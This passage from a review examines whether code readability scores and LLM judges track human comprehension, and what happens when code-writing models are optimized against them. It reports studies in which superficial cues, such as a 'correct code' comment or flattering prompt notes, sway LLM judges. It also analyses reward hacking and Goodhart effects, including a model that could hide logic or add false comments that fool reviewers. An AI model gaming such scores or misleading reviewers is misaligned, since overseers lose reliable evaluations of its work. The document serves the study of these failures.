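They first tried to predict the results for single pieces of code, using Scalabrino's data and Buse and Weimer's ratings. They compared their models with a naive baseline, such as always guessing the most common result. Only 48 percent of the models beat it when predicting average results for each piece of code. For the number of correct answers, the best type of model improved on the baseline by 5 percent.

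When comparing two pieces of code, 97 percent of the models beat the baseline. The table gives the results as F1 scores. GPT-5.4, a current OpenAI model when the team ran this test in April 2026, served as an LLM judge and had no training on the data.

| Which of two pieces of code has... | Naive baseline | Best trained model | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the higher readability rating? | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
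| more readers claiming to understand it? | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| more correct answers? | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| fewer claims followed by a wrong answer? | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.30 |

On these figures, trained models predict comparisons of correct answers about as well as comparisons of ratings, which no earlier study had come close to. However, the way the team built and split the data may have inflated the results. They formed 2,500 ordered pairs from Scalabrino's 50 methods, so each method appears in about 100 pairs, and then split the data at random into ten parts for training and testing. If they split it by pair, nearly every method in a test pair also appeared in dozens of training pairs, and the training data often included the same two methods in reverse order. A model could then do well by learning how the 50 methods rank, without learning anything that applies to new methods. A fairer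 test would use only methods that don't appear in the training data.

GPT-5.4's results are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. GPT-5.4 could not have learned the ranking from the training pairs, and its advantage over the baseline was much smaller. It did worse than the baseline on false claims, as did the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder.

De Silva and colleagues suspect that the two LLM judges relied on the surface cues that make people feel they understand. In 1,462 of the 2,500 pairs, the method that more people claimed to understand also had more false claims of understanding. The judges chose wrongly in about 66 percent of these pairs when the prompt showed the methods in one order and 77 percent when it reversed them. The pairs were otherwise identical, so the difference comes from the order.

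Part of this result has a less worrying explanation. When more people claim to understand a method, the number of false claims will tend to rise too, even if each claim is just as reliable. The prompt also had the judges pick the more understandable method, not the one more likely to mislead. GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning turned off, and a newer model that worked through the code might do better.

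The pairs in all these tests were methods that did different jobs. A developer choosing among an AI model's candidates has to compare several attempts at the same job, some of which may be wrong. De Silva and colleagues leave testing their models on different versions of the same code to future work.

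## Do the scores hold up on AI-written code?

Every readability model described so far learned from ratings of code that people wrote. Their scores could be wrong for AI-written code, which often has clean formatting and plenty of comments even when its logic is needlessly complicated. Before using a score to steer a code-writing model, a developer needs to know whether the score still matches people's opinions of that model's code. Most of the scores do badly on this test, even though it is easier than predicting whether people understand the code.

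### Developers' ratings of AI-written Java

Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues ran this test in *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*. Collecting enough human ratings to fine-tune a code-writing AI is expensive, so they wanted to know whether an existing readability model could replace developers' ratings. They had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo write Java solutions to 64 puzzles from Code Golf, a programming game. They kept the solutions that ran, made sense and fit within 50 lines, which left 120 snippets covering 49 puzzles.

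They then interviewed 15 developers about what makes code readable. The developers compared snippets three at a time, saying which two were most alike and how the third differed. The researchers condensed the answers into 12 aspects. Most of these, such as naming, nesting and layout, resemble features in the older models. Three concern meaning: whether the code has an understandable goal, gives enough context, and follows familiar patterns.

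Finally, 390 Java programmers judged about seven snippets each. They rated each snippet on the 12 aspects, then said whether it was readable. The researchers labeled each snippet by majority opinion and dropped 11 that had no clear majority. That left 109 snippets, 93 labeled readable and 16 unreadable. The table compares these labels with four readability models, using a correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

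| Readability model | Snippets it labeled readable (of 120) | Correlation with developers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Scalabrino | 73 | 0.325 |
| Mi | 82 | 0.033 |
| Posnett | 118 | −0.036 |
| Dorn | 77 | −0.038 |

Posnett's formula matched the developers' ratings on more than 80 percent of the snippets by labeling nearly everything readable, but it missed all 16 that they found unreadable. Scalabrino's model did better. These figures imply that it flagged roughly 12 of the 16 unreadable snippets, along with about 30 that developers found readable. As a filter, it would catch most of the code that developers find unreadable, but about 70 percent of the code it rejected would be readable to them.

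Sergeyuk and colleagues describe their result inconsistently. They report a "limited correlation" in the abstract, call the correlation for Scalabrino's model moderate in the results section, and say in the discussion that none of the models "significantly correlated with human ratings." They report no significance test, and a standard one would contradict the claim in the discussion. The correlation for Scalabrino's model is 0.325 across 109 snippets, which gives a chi-squared statistic of about 11.5, far above the 3.84 threshold for significance. The test assumes that the snippets are independent, and they are not fully independent because some solve the same puzzle, but the margin is wide. The other three correlations are indistinguishable from zero. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code, describes the result as "only limited correlation,"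 which fits the numbers better than the claim in the discussion.

The ratings themselves may explain part of the weakness. As with human-written code, raters disagreed a lot. Even after considering the same 12 aspects, they agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (0.14, where 1 is full agreement), and grouping them by experience hardly helped. However, *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) reports good agreement among developers with similar professional backgrounds, so a score fitted to one team's opinions might work better than a general one.

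### Equal scores, different faults

Ye and colleagues studied much more recent models than ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. They gave 2,735 Python tasks to GPT-5, Claude 4.6, DeepSeek-v4, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5. Of these tasks, 1,735 came from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and 1,000 came from open-source projects. Each task came with a human solution from before 2022, so they could compare human and AI code that did the same job. They scored both with the readability model they had built from Dorn's ratings.

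The AI code scored higher than the human code in 57 percent of the comparisons on open-source tasks and 51 percent on LeetCode. Results for individual models ranged from 42 percent for GPT-5 on LeetCode to 65 percent for Gemini 3 on open-source tasks. Across more than 13,000 comparisons, the overall difference was statistically significant but small.

This shows that AI-written and human-written code score about equally, not that people find them equally readable. Their scoring model made frequent mistakes even on human-written code, the only kind it was trained on. They excluded AI solutions that failed LeetCode's tests, but the open-source functions had no tests to run, so some of the high-scoring AI code for those functions may be wrong.

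To find out what was behind the scores, Ye and colleagues paired the human solution for each task with the highest-scoring of the five AI solutions. This form of best-of-n selection had a large effect. In a random sample of 1,000 pairs, the AI code now scored higher in 81 percent of the open-source pairs and 66 percent of the LeetCode pairs. They did not test whether people understood the selected solutions any better.

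Two of the researchers then read each pair and listed the faults in whichever solution had scored lower. These were the most common:

| Fault | Times found in human code | Times found in AI code |
|---|---|---|
| Missing comments | 60 | 10 |
| Inconsistent style | 58 | 15 |
| Needless complexity | 41 | 48 |
| Poor structure | 24 | 16 |
| Poor naming | 22 | 21 |
| Redundant comments | 3 | 24 |

The human code scored lower in 733 pairs and the AI code in 267, so each column shows the mix of faults within its group, not how common each fault is overall. The human programmers mostly explained too little and formatted inconsistently, while the AI models mostly wrote more than the task needed. In one example from the paper, an AI-written function has the comment "Check if the number is greater than 0" directly above the line `if x > 0:`.

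The researchers also found three faults in AI code that were not on their original list: unexplained calls to unfamiliar libraries, several variables doing the same job, and blank lines that separate nothing meaningful. Some readability models could score code higher for such blank lines, since blank lines were associated with high ratings in Buse and Weimer's data.

Code with different faults can get the same score because a readability model combines many features into one number. Suppose a scorer starts at ten and takes off three points for cramped lines and three for needless branches. A human-written function with cramped lines and simple logic gets seven, and so does a neatly spaced AI-written function with a branch that can never run. A formatting tool can fix the cramped lines without anyone having to understand the code, but a reader has to trace the conditions that lead to the extra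 branch to find out that it never runs.

Some faults don't lower a readability score. A model that counts line lengths and dictionary words doesn't measure whether the reader knows a library, which was the problem with Scalabrino and colleagues' `getCookie(url)` example. Ye and colleagues looked for faults only in the lower-scoring half of each pair, so they did not list the AI code's faults in the 733 pairs where it scored higher. Their results therefore can't show how often high-scoring AI code has such faults.

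Users can raise the score somewhat by asking for readable code. Ye and colleagues tested different prompts with Claude 4.6 and found that adding instructions about style or about what to avoid raised the scores significantly compared with a bare request. But differences between the prompts explained less than 30 percent of the variation in scores.

### LLM judges as readability raters

An LLM judge seems a natural replacement for these models because it can consider names, comments and logic together, without anyone choosing its features in advance. In *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models as raters on 656 human-written fragments from the datasets of Buse and Weimer, Dorn, and Scalabrino. Each model scored the fragments from 0 to 20 and gave a short reason. The researchers varied the prompts and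 settings, producing 1.4 million evaluations in a benchmark they call CoReEval.

The judges' scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.25 in Java, 0.02 in Python and 0.00 in CUDA, which programmers use for graphics chips. Scalabrino's model reached 0.31 in Java. This comparison may be unfair to the judges, because Scalabrino and colleagues developed their model with ratings from the same three datasets. The judges' figures also combine all ten judges, six of which were small models with at most about 7 billion parameters. The larger ones included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, both from 2024.

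The judges also rated more of the fragments as readable than the human raters did, 65 percent compared with 44 percent. The gap was widest for CUDA, where the judges rated 49 percent as readable and the human raters 16 percent.

The judges look better when measured by average error. On ordinary Java code, their ratings were off by an average of 0.97 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.09 for Scalabrino's model. On Java code written to test other code, the errors were 0.88 and 1.19. A judge can have a small average error and still correlate weakly with people's ratings if it gives most fragments similar, middling scores. Such a judge could estimate the average readability of a project reasonably well, but it would be little help in best-of-n selection, which depends on ranking the candidates correctly.

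The judges' explanations are also a poor guide to how accurate their scores are. Comments, naming, indentation and structure made up 82 percent of the aspects they mentioned, but the prompts had listed these as criteria. Ouédraogo and colleagues then tried prompts listing other criteria that developers value. For ordinary Java code, the share of explanations mentioning nesting rose from 12 to 85 percent, and the share mentioning the code's goal from 7 to 70 percent. Yet the average error with the new prompts was slightly higher, at 1.01 compared with 0.97. For test code, it fell from 0.88 to 0.83.

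### Cues that change a judge's verdict

A judge may also change its verdict when only the appearance of the code changes. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, showed this for verdicts on correctness, which, unlike readability, has a definite answer. In each of five programming languages, they took 200 beginner-level contest problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They removed all comments, then compared six judges' verdicts before and after adding a superficial cue.

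One cue was the comment "correct code" at the top of the program. Another was replacing every variable name with 24 random letters. Neither changes what the program does. The table shows the percentage of incorrect Python programs that each of four of the judges accepted as correct.

| Judge | No cue | "Correct code" comment | Random 24-letter names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9 | 49.0 | 44.6 |
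| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3 | 34.7 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5 | 41.9 | 18.1 |

The comment also raised the share of correct programs these judges accepted, by 7.5 to 34 percentage points, so its main effect was to make them more lenient. Overall accuracy rose slightly for Claude and Llama, which had been rejecting many correct programs. But if a developer uses a judge to choose between candidates and only some of them have the comment, an incorrect program with the comment has an advantage over a correct one without it.

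The effect of names was smaller, averaging 4.3 percentage points across all judges and languages. In another test on Python, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged code more favorably as the random names got longer, although Moon and colleagues note that people might find such names harder to interpret. Because the names were meaningless, the experiment doesn't show whether long, descriptive names would have the same effect.

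Unnecessary code can also make a judge more likely to accept an incorrect program. Moon and colleagues added complete functions that the program never used. Adding one had no consistent effect, but with eight, Gemini accepted about 53 percent of the incorrect Python programs, up from 36.5 percent. The judge may have been responding to length alone. Either way, a developer who relied on such a judge could reward needless complexity, the fault that Ye and colleagues found most often in low-scoring AI code.

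Comments can also make a model reject correct code. When a comment described the wrong task, GPT-4o accepted only 60 percent of the correct Java programs, down from 87 percent. The comment in `total_sales` matches none of the six cues. It describes the right task, but the loop below it fails to do that task.

Moon and colleagues tried to reduce these effects by having Gemini write test cases before judging the code. The "correct code" comment still raised its acceptance of incorrect Python programs by 6.7 percentage points, compared with 11.7 under the original prompt. Its average accuracy without any cue fell from 72 to 67 percent.

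Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, left the code alone and changed only how the prompt described it. Their judges saw one correct and one incorrect candidate and had to pick the better one. The prompt included a note praising or describing the first candidate, usually with a contrasting note about the second. If a note draws the judge toward the first candidate, accuracy goes up when that candidate is correct and down when it is incorrect. These are results for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on code generation:

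| Note about the first candidate | Accuracy when the first is correct (%) | Accuracy when the second is correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 67.5 | 75.4 |
| Edited for clarity and correctness | 76.7 | 65.5 |
| Confident, constructive tone | 76.4 | 66.9 |
| Follows an expert handbook | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| Preferred by 90 percent of developers | 61.3 | 76.0 |
| Extended and highly detailed | 57.6 | 80.2 |

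This judge favored code that a note in the prompt described as edited for clarity, but disfavored code described as popular or highly detailed. The effects were often larger on hard problems. On hard code repairs with the correct candidate placed second, the note about clarity reduced the judge's accuracy from 55 to 37 percent. An AI model that describes its own code as "refactored for clarity" could give a judge a similar cue.

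Qwen3-4B is far smaller than the judges a leading AI company would use. Zhao and colleagues also report that a general-purpose Qwen judge gave a verdict in the required format on only about 44 percent of inputs. But they found similar effects in a proprietary GPT model. When that model had to choose between two software tests, a note saying that the correct one came with rich formatting and trivia reduced its accuracy from 77 to 63 percent.

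### Evidence in the judges' favor

When researchers compare judges with people on ordinary tasks, the judges often do better than in the studies by Moon's and Zhao's teams, which set out to find weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which some judges' scores correlated fairly strongly with human scores for AI-written code, translations between programming languages, and summaries of code, though results varied by task. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) introduces SWE-Judge, which combines several judging methods. Its scores tracked human scores better than those of every alternative tested on four datasets covering code generation, repair and summarization.

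The choice of judge also matters. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), Crupi and colleagues tested judges on 374 Java and Python problems. Zhao and colleagues report that large proprietary models were the most reliable, while smaller ones often accepted incorrect code.

Most of these judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and language models have since become much better at programming. A current model might well find the error in `total_sales` regardless of the comment. Among the older judges, comments describing the wrong task misled GPT-4o more than the smaller GPT-4o mini, so size alone did not prevent the problem. Finding errors is also a different skill from predicting what people will find readable. In De Silva and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off barely beat the naive baseline at picking the method that people had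 rated more readable.

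## Why would optimizing a score separate seeming clear from being clear?

Choosing the highest-scoring code also raises other qualities that correlate with the score, and it raises the most strongly correlated ones most. Readability scores correlate more strongly with people's impressions of code than with their understanding of it, so selection should improve the impressions faster. This widens the gap between seeming clear and being clear, but it doesn't by itself make code harder to understand.

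### A calculation with three quantities

Suppose a model writes many versions of the same function. Each version has a score, and its readers have an average perceived understanding and an average comprehension. All three are measured in standard deviations from the average version. Suppose also that all three are normally distributed, and that the score correlates at 0.6 with perceived understanding and at 0.25 with comprehension.

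Both correlations are invented, but they are close to some measured ones. *Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) presents a readability model whose scores correlate with human ratings at 0.63 on average across six datasets. The strongest correlation Scalabrino and colleagues found between any metric and correct answers was a Kendall's tau with an absolute value of 0.16, which corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.25 in normally distributed data. These figures come from comparing different pieces of code, so the correlations among versions of one function could be higher or lower.

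If the developer keeps the highest-scoring of n versions, these are the expected results:

```text
score of the winner         = n × ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx
perceived understanding     = 0.6 × score of the winner
comprehension               = 0.25 × score of the winner
```

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives a general version of the first formula. The other two use the fact that if one normal variable is s units above average, another is expected to be s times their correlation above average.

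| Versions written | Score | Perceived understanding | Comprehension | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.63 | 0.88 |

Comprehension rises in every row, so selection helps readers. But perceived understanding rises 2.4 times as fast, and the gap widens as the developer generates more versions. A version with the average scores for the best of 100 would seem clearer than 93 percent of versions but be better understood than only 73 percent. The version selected from 100 would be harder to understand than the average version in about a quarter of cases, but would seem harder in only about 4 percent.

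Some evidence suggests that selection works like this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had language models write 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, then picked answers using reward models trained to predict preferences. The results closely resembled a choice among independent normal variables based on imperfect information. But the preferences came from a larger reward model, so the experiment didn't measure how well people understood the answers.

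### How comprehension could fall

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which aiming at a measure weakens its connection to the goal. The calculation above is a case of regressional Goodhart, in which the measure equals the goal plus noise. Selecting for a high measure also selects for noise, so the goal improves less than the measure does. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional Goodhart is just the ordinary error of an imperfect correlation, whereas Goodhart's law is about things going unexpectedly wrong.

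Whether noise alone can do harm depends on how large the errors get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors have only a weak effect. But if very large errors are common enough, the top options score highly mostly because of error, and selecting more strongly for the score makes the outcome worse. This is less likely with readability models whose scores run only from 0 to 1, since their errors can't grow without limit.

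Errors of ordinary size can still do harm if they are concentrated in one kind of code. In an example adapted from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a score is exactly right for versions more than one standard deviation above or below average comprehension. For the versions in between, it has random errors with a standard deviation of 2. Versions that score above 1 average 0.74 standard deviations above normal comprehension. For versions that score above 3, the average drops to 0.34, because nearly all of them are middling versions with large errors in their favor.

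Comprehension can also fall when effort moves from a text's structure to its surface. This happened with English prose when textbook publishers began to target formulas based on word difficulty and sentence length. Armbruster, Osborn and Davison (1985), in *Readability Formulas May Be Dangerous to Your Textbooks*, describe writers who "write to formula" by splitting sentences and dropping words such as "because." In their example, a passage on why a leaf's pores close at night becomes a list of short facts. The list scores better, but the pupil has to work out which fact causes which.

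*Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas* (Anderson and Davison, 1986) describes an experiment by Charrow and Charrow that tested how well people understood rewritten jury instructions. One set used simpler words and shorter sentences, which improved its readability score, but people remembered it no better than the originals, and in some cases worse. Another set drew attention to the central ideas and matched the sentence structure to the content. Its score hardly changed, but people recalled and paraphrased it significantly better.

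Easy texts tend to have short sentences, but shortening the sentences doesn't necessarily make a text easier to read. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure causal Goodhart. The same may be true of code, and developers already target its surface features. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) steers models toward more comments, conventional names and fewer branches, while *Decomposer* (2026), which turns music into programs, uses a readability reward partly adapted from Buse and Weimer's work. Changing such features is harmless if everything else stays the same, but not if the model gets worse at something the score leaves out. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), for example, a legal model produced more citations and legal jargon after training while its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points.

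In extremal Goodhart, optimization produces code unlike any that the score was fitted to. Posnett and colleagues' formula rewards each extra line, no matter how many there are, so adding 50 blank lines to the faulty Java loop would raise its score above 0.999 but spread five lines of code over more than one screen. None of the fragments the students rated was nearly that long, so their ratings could not show where extra space stops helping. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this kind of failure may not show up under weak optimization. A trial that picks the best of four versions could go well even if training would later produce code like the padded loop.

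### Hiding complexity

A model could also raise its score by moving difficult logic into another function. Suppose a function uses five nested conditions to decide who gets a refund. If the model moves them into a function called `is_eligible`, the original becomes short and tidy. This often helps, because a reader who trusts the name can skip the details. But a reviewer checking the refund rules must now find and read the other function, and may not realize it contains anything unusual.

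Here is a simple model of the harmful case, again with invented numbers. "Clarity" is how simple the logic is, and "hiding" is how much of the logic a reader needs but can't see.

```text
score         = clarity + 2 × hiding
comprehension = clarity − hiding
```

Suppose clarity and hiding vary independently in the code the model already writes, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The correlation between the score and comprehension is then 0.32. If a developer selects among existing outputs, each extra point of score comes with an average gain of 0.25 in comprehension.

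Now suppose that training can change both features equally easily and changes each in proportion to its effect on the score. For every unit of clarity, training adds two units of hiding. The score rises by 5 and comprehension falls by 1, or 0.2 for each point of score. Training therefore harms readers, even though selection with the same score and starting model helps them. A developer who tested the score on existing code would find a positive correlation with comprehension and could wrongly conclude that the score was safe to train on.

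This resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, in which an incentive leads an agent to change something that affects the measure but had hardly varied before. The name comes from a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant class the effect under adversarial Goodhart, in which someone other than the person using the measure causes the failure. This can happen with a code-writing model that has no intention to deceive, as long as training reinforces hiding because it scores well.

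### Formulas for overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far they could push a learned reward before quality fell. They used language models that answered general written instructions. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices. Gao and colleagues then optimized answers against these learned models and checked them with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the learned score kept going up. These formulas fitted the results:

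```text
best-of-n:               R = d × (α − β × d)
reinforcement learning:  R = d × (α − β × log d)
```

R is the gain in gold score, and d measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the learned reward model.

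If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the gain is 0.90 at n = 16, peaks at 1.00 near n = 150, and drops to 0.66 at n = 60,000. If β were zero, the gain would never fall, as in the calculation with three quantities. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, and link α to the regressional kind. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

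Later work extended these results and changed how researchers explain them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that the gold score falls because answers the reward model overrates tend to be bad. Aouad and colleagues found that the highest achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons.

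Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under best-of-n, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. They call a rise followed by a fall inevitable, but their theorem also allows quality to rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall and then rise. Experiments would be needed to find out which of these happens with a readability score.

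Gao and colleagues treat the gold model's choices as the truth in all their experiments. They acknowledge that real labelers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and that their experiments don't capture this. For readability, their formulas could at most describe how optimizing a score affects people's ratings, because the formulas have no term for a difference between those ratings and how well people understand the code.

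### Errors that people share with the score

People can easily see some of a score's errors. Wang and Barr describe a compact function that finds the day of the week using a table of month offsets hidden in a string. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest mark, yet four established readability models placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles of the benchmark's code. If training pushed a model toward code like this, reviewers would notice and could send it back.

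A score learned from ratings can also pick up the raters' mistakes, such as believing a confident but false comment. A code-writing model trained on the score could then learn to add such comments. These would raise the score and also mislead reviewers, who trust comments just as the raters did.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes the general argument by separating what a developer wants, what hurried human evaluators approve, and what the training reward measures. A reward that imitates the evaluators has their weaknesses too. In the programming task they studied, the reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, while actual correctness correlated at only 0.49. Wen and colleagues add that fooling people is harder than exploiting a reward, because the model never observes people's judgments during training and so has to find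 tricks that work on both.

As developers correct a readability score, mistakes that human raters also make could become a larger share of its remaining errors. Developers who see a model padding its code with blank lines can add a penalty or collect new ratings, but they won't hear complaints about a false comment that everyone believed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, with smaller gains each time. Fresh ratings can correct a score where it disagrees with the raters, but they can't reveal a mistake that the new raters also make.

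For readability scores, this argument is inferred from how the scores are built. It depends on raters and reviewers having similar weaknesses, which may not be true if the raters were students glancing at short fragments and the reviewers are experts who run the code. A score based on fixed rules could also be wrong in ways that no person would be.

### Mild optimization, correctness tests and better scores

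A developer might avoid most of these problems by optimizing only a little. In the first calculation, the gap between perceived understanding and comprehension is 0.36 for the best of four versions and 0.88 for the best of 100. But comprehension also improves less with four versions, and perceived understanding still rises 2.4 times as fast as comprehension.

Mild optimization helps more when the danger is hidden complexity. Developers often penalize a model during training for moving away from its original outputs. In the clarity and hiding example, large changes in hiding would bring a heavy penalty because the original model varies it so little. The best strategy under the penalty adds half a unit of hiding for each unit of clarity, so comprehension rises. However, Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not measurably improve the gold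 score at a given distance from the original model. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for finding the point where further optimization starts to do harm, but it needs examples of the true reward, which for readability means measuring comprehension. They also recommend a softer form of best-of-n that sometimes picks a version other than the highest-scoring one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this softer form on models that control robots, choosing among 75 candidate actions. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations, and the paper calls the remedy modest.

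Another answer is to reward correctness as well, for example by rejecting any version that fails a set of tests. Good tests would catch errors like the one in `total_sales`, but code that passes them can still seem clearer than it is. A comment could say that a loop leaves out the last day when the loop correctly includes it. The code would pass every test, but the comment could mislead the next programmer who changes it.

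The remaining hope is that scores will become good enough for the code that models actually produce. They don't have to resist every possible form of gaming, which is too much to ask. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that, except in trivial cases, a score that did so would have to rank all possible behaviors exactly as the true goal does. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites evidence that larger reward models lead to higher true scores, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that combining several reward models reduces overoptimization but doesn't eliminate it.

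Wang and Barr propose using readability measures to guide the training of language models. They tested their measure on 13 kinds of change meant to make code less readable, such as using unrelated names and adding branches that can never run. The score fell for 94 percent of the altered Java classes and 88 percent of the Python ones, which is good evidence that the measure would resist some crude tricks. But none of the 13 changes added a false comment, and removing comments counted as making the code worse.

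A score that predicts ratings better could widen the gap. Suppose the score in the first calculation tracks comprehension only because it tracks perceived understanding. The correlation between perceived understanding and comprehension must then be 0.25 / 0.6, or about 0.42. If an improved score predicted perceived understanding perfectly, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 versions would raise comprehension by 1.05 standard deviations instead of 0.63. But it would raise perceived understanding by 2.51 instead of 1.50, so the gap would grow from 0.88 to 1.46. To close the gap, a developer would need a score that tracks comprehension at least as closely as it tracks perceived understanding, and ratings alone aren't enough to build or check one.

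## What happens when a model is trained to raise a code-quality score?

Training a model on a code-quality score reliably raises that score. When the model is also rewarded for passing tests, its code usually works about as well as before, and in one blind comparison people clearly preferred it. None of the experiments described here tested whether people understood the code better.

Most of these experiments use a static analyzer or an LLM judge. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, 130 aimed to improve readability or maintainability. Among those that did so by training, 16 used a static analyzer, 14 tests, 13 another language model, and five a reward model, and some used more than one. Rewards based on people's readability ratings are rarer. One example is Decomposer, the music-to-program system whose reward borrows partly from Buse and Weimer. The closest evidence therefore comes from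 scores that were not fitted to readability ratings but overlap with readability because they count things like missing comments and tangled conditions.

### A reward built from an analyzer's findings

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, trained three small language models on a score built from static analyzers. Their software runs several tools over a piece of Python code and collects the findings, such as missing docstrings, poor names, unused imports, functions with too many branches, and outdated cryptography. Each finding adds to a total, W. An informational note adds 0.5, a low-severity problem 1, a medium one 2.5, a high one 5 and a critical one 10. The quality score is 1 when there are no findings and falls toward 0 as W grows, and it makes up half of the reward:

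```text
quality = 1 / (1 + W)
reward  = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality
```

Format is 1 if the model puts its answer in a single proper code block, and correctness is the share of tests the code passes. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several programs for the same problem, then makes those whose reward is above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

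With these weights, a tidy program that fails every test can earn more than one that works:

| Program | W | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every test, no findings | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fails every test, no findings | 0 | 0.70 |
| Passes every test, one medium finding | 2.5 | 0.64 |
| Passes every test, one medium and two low findings | 4.5 | 0.59 |

The break-even point is W = 1.5, or one low-severity finding and one informational note. If the model's only outputs were the tidy, broken program and the working program with three findings, training would push it toward the broken one. Removing the last few findings also raises the reward the most. Fixing a program's only low-severity problem adds 0.25 to the reward, but cutting W from 10 to 9 adds less than 0.005.

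The analyzers' rules don't check whether a docstring or comment is true. The docstring in `total_sales` satisfies the rule that a function must have one, even though the function doesn't do what the docstring describes. Only the tests could lower the reward for that error.

In practice, two of the three models improved on both quality and correctness. Robeyns and Aitchison compared each model with a copy that went through the same training without the quality term:

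| Model | Quality, without the term | Quality, with it | Tests passed, without the term | Tests passed, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

OLMo passed 29 percent fewer tests with the quality term than without it. The reward formula still scores this as an improvement, because the gain in quality adds 0.037 and the loss in correctness subtracts only 0.026. Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that quality improved without any loss of correctness, which is true of Qwen and Llama but not of OLMo. OLMo was the smallest and least capable of the three, so it may have found tidy code much easier to learn than working code. The paper reports no margins of error for these figures.

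The programming problems also contained the kinds of faults that the analyzers detect. Robeyns and Aitchison found standard exercises too simple for these rules to separate good code from bad, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, write 200 problems with flawed starter code. In one, the starter code scrambles category names with an obsolete hash function and writes to a log file that the task doesn't call for. The quality term may bring smaller gains on ordinary work, which has fewer such faults to remove.

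### Which code did people prefer?

Robeyns and Aitchison tested for reward hacking by showing people pairs of solutions to the same problem, one from Qwen trained with the quality term and one from the copy trained without it. They randomized the order and hid which model wrote which solution. People chose the quality-trained model's code in 78.6 percent of 159 comparisons (95 percent confidence interval of about 72 to 84 percent).

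This is good evidence that the score captured something people value, and that the model hadn't just found an obvious loophole. But the raters were told to "Choose which code snippet you think is of higher quality." They did not have to say what the code did or find a fault in it, so their choices, like readability ratings, recorded impressions.

The paper's examples show that some of the improvement is real. In one, the code written without quality training sorts a list before counting how many pairs are out of order, so the count is always zero. The quality-trained model's version leaves the list unsorted and counts correctly. But it also computes an unused hash of the data, which could distract a reader.

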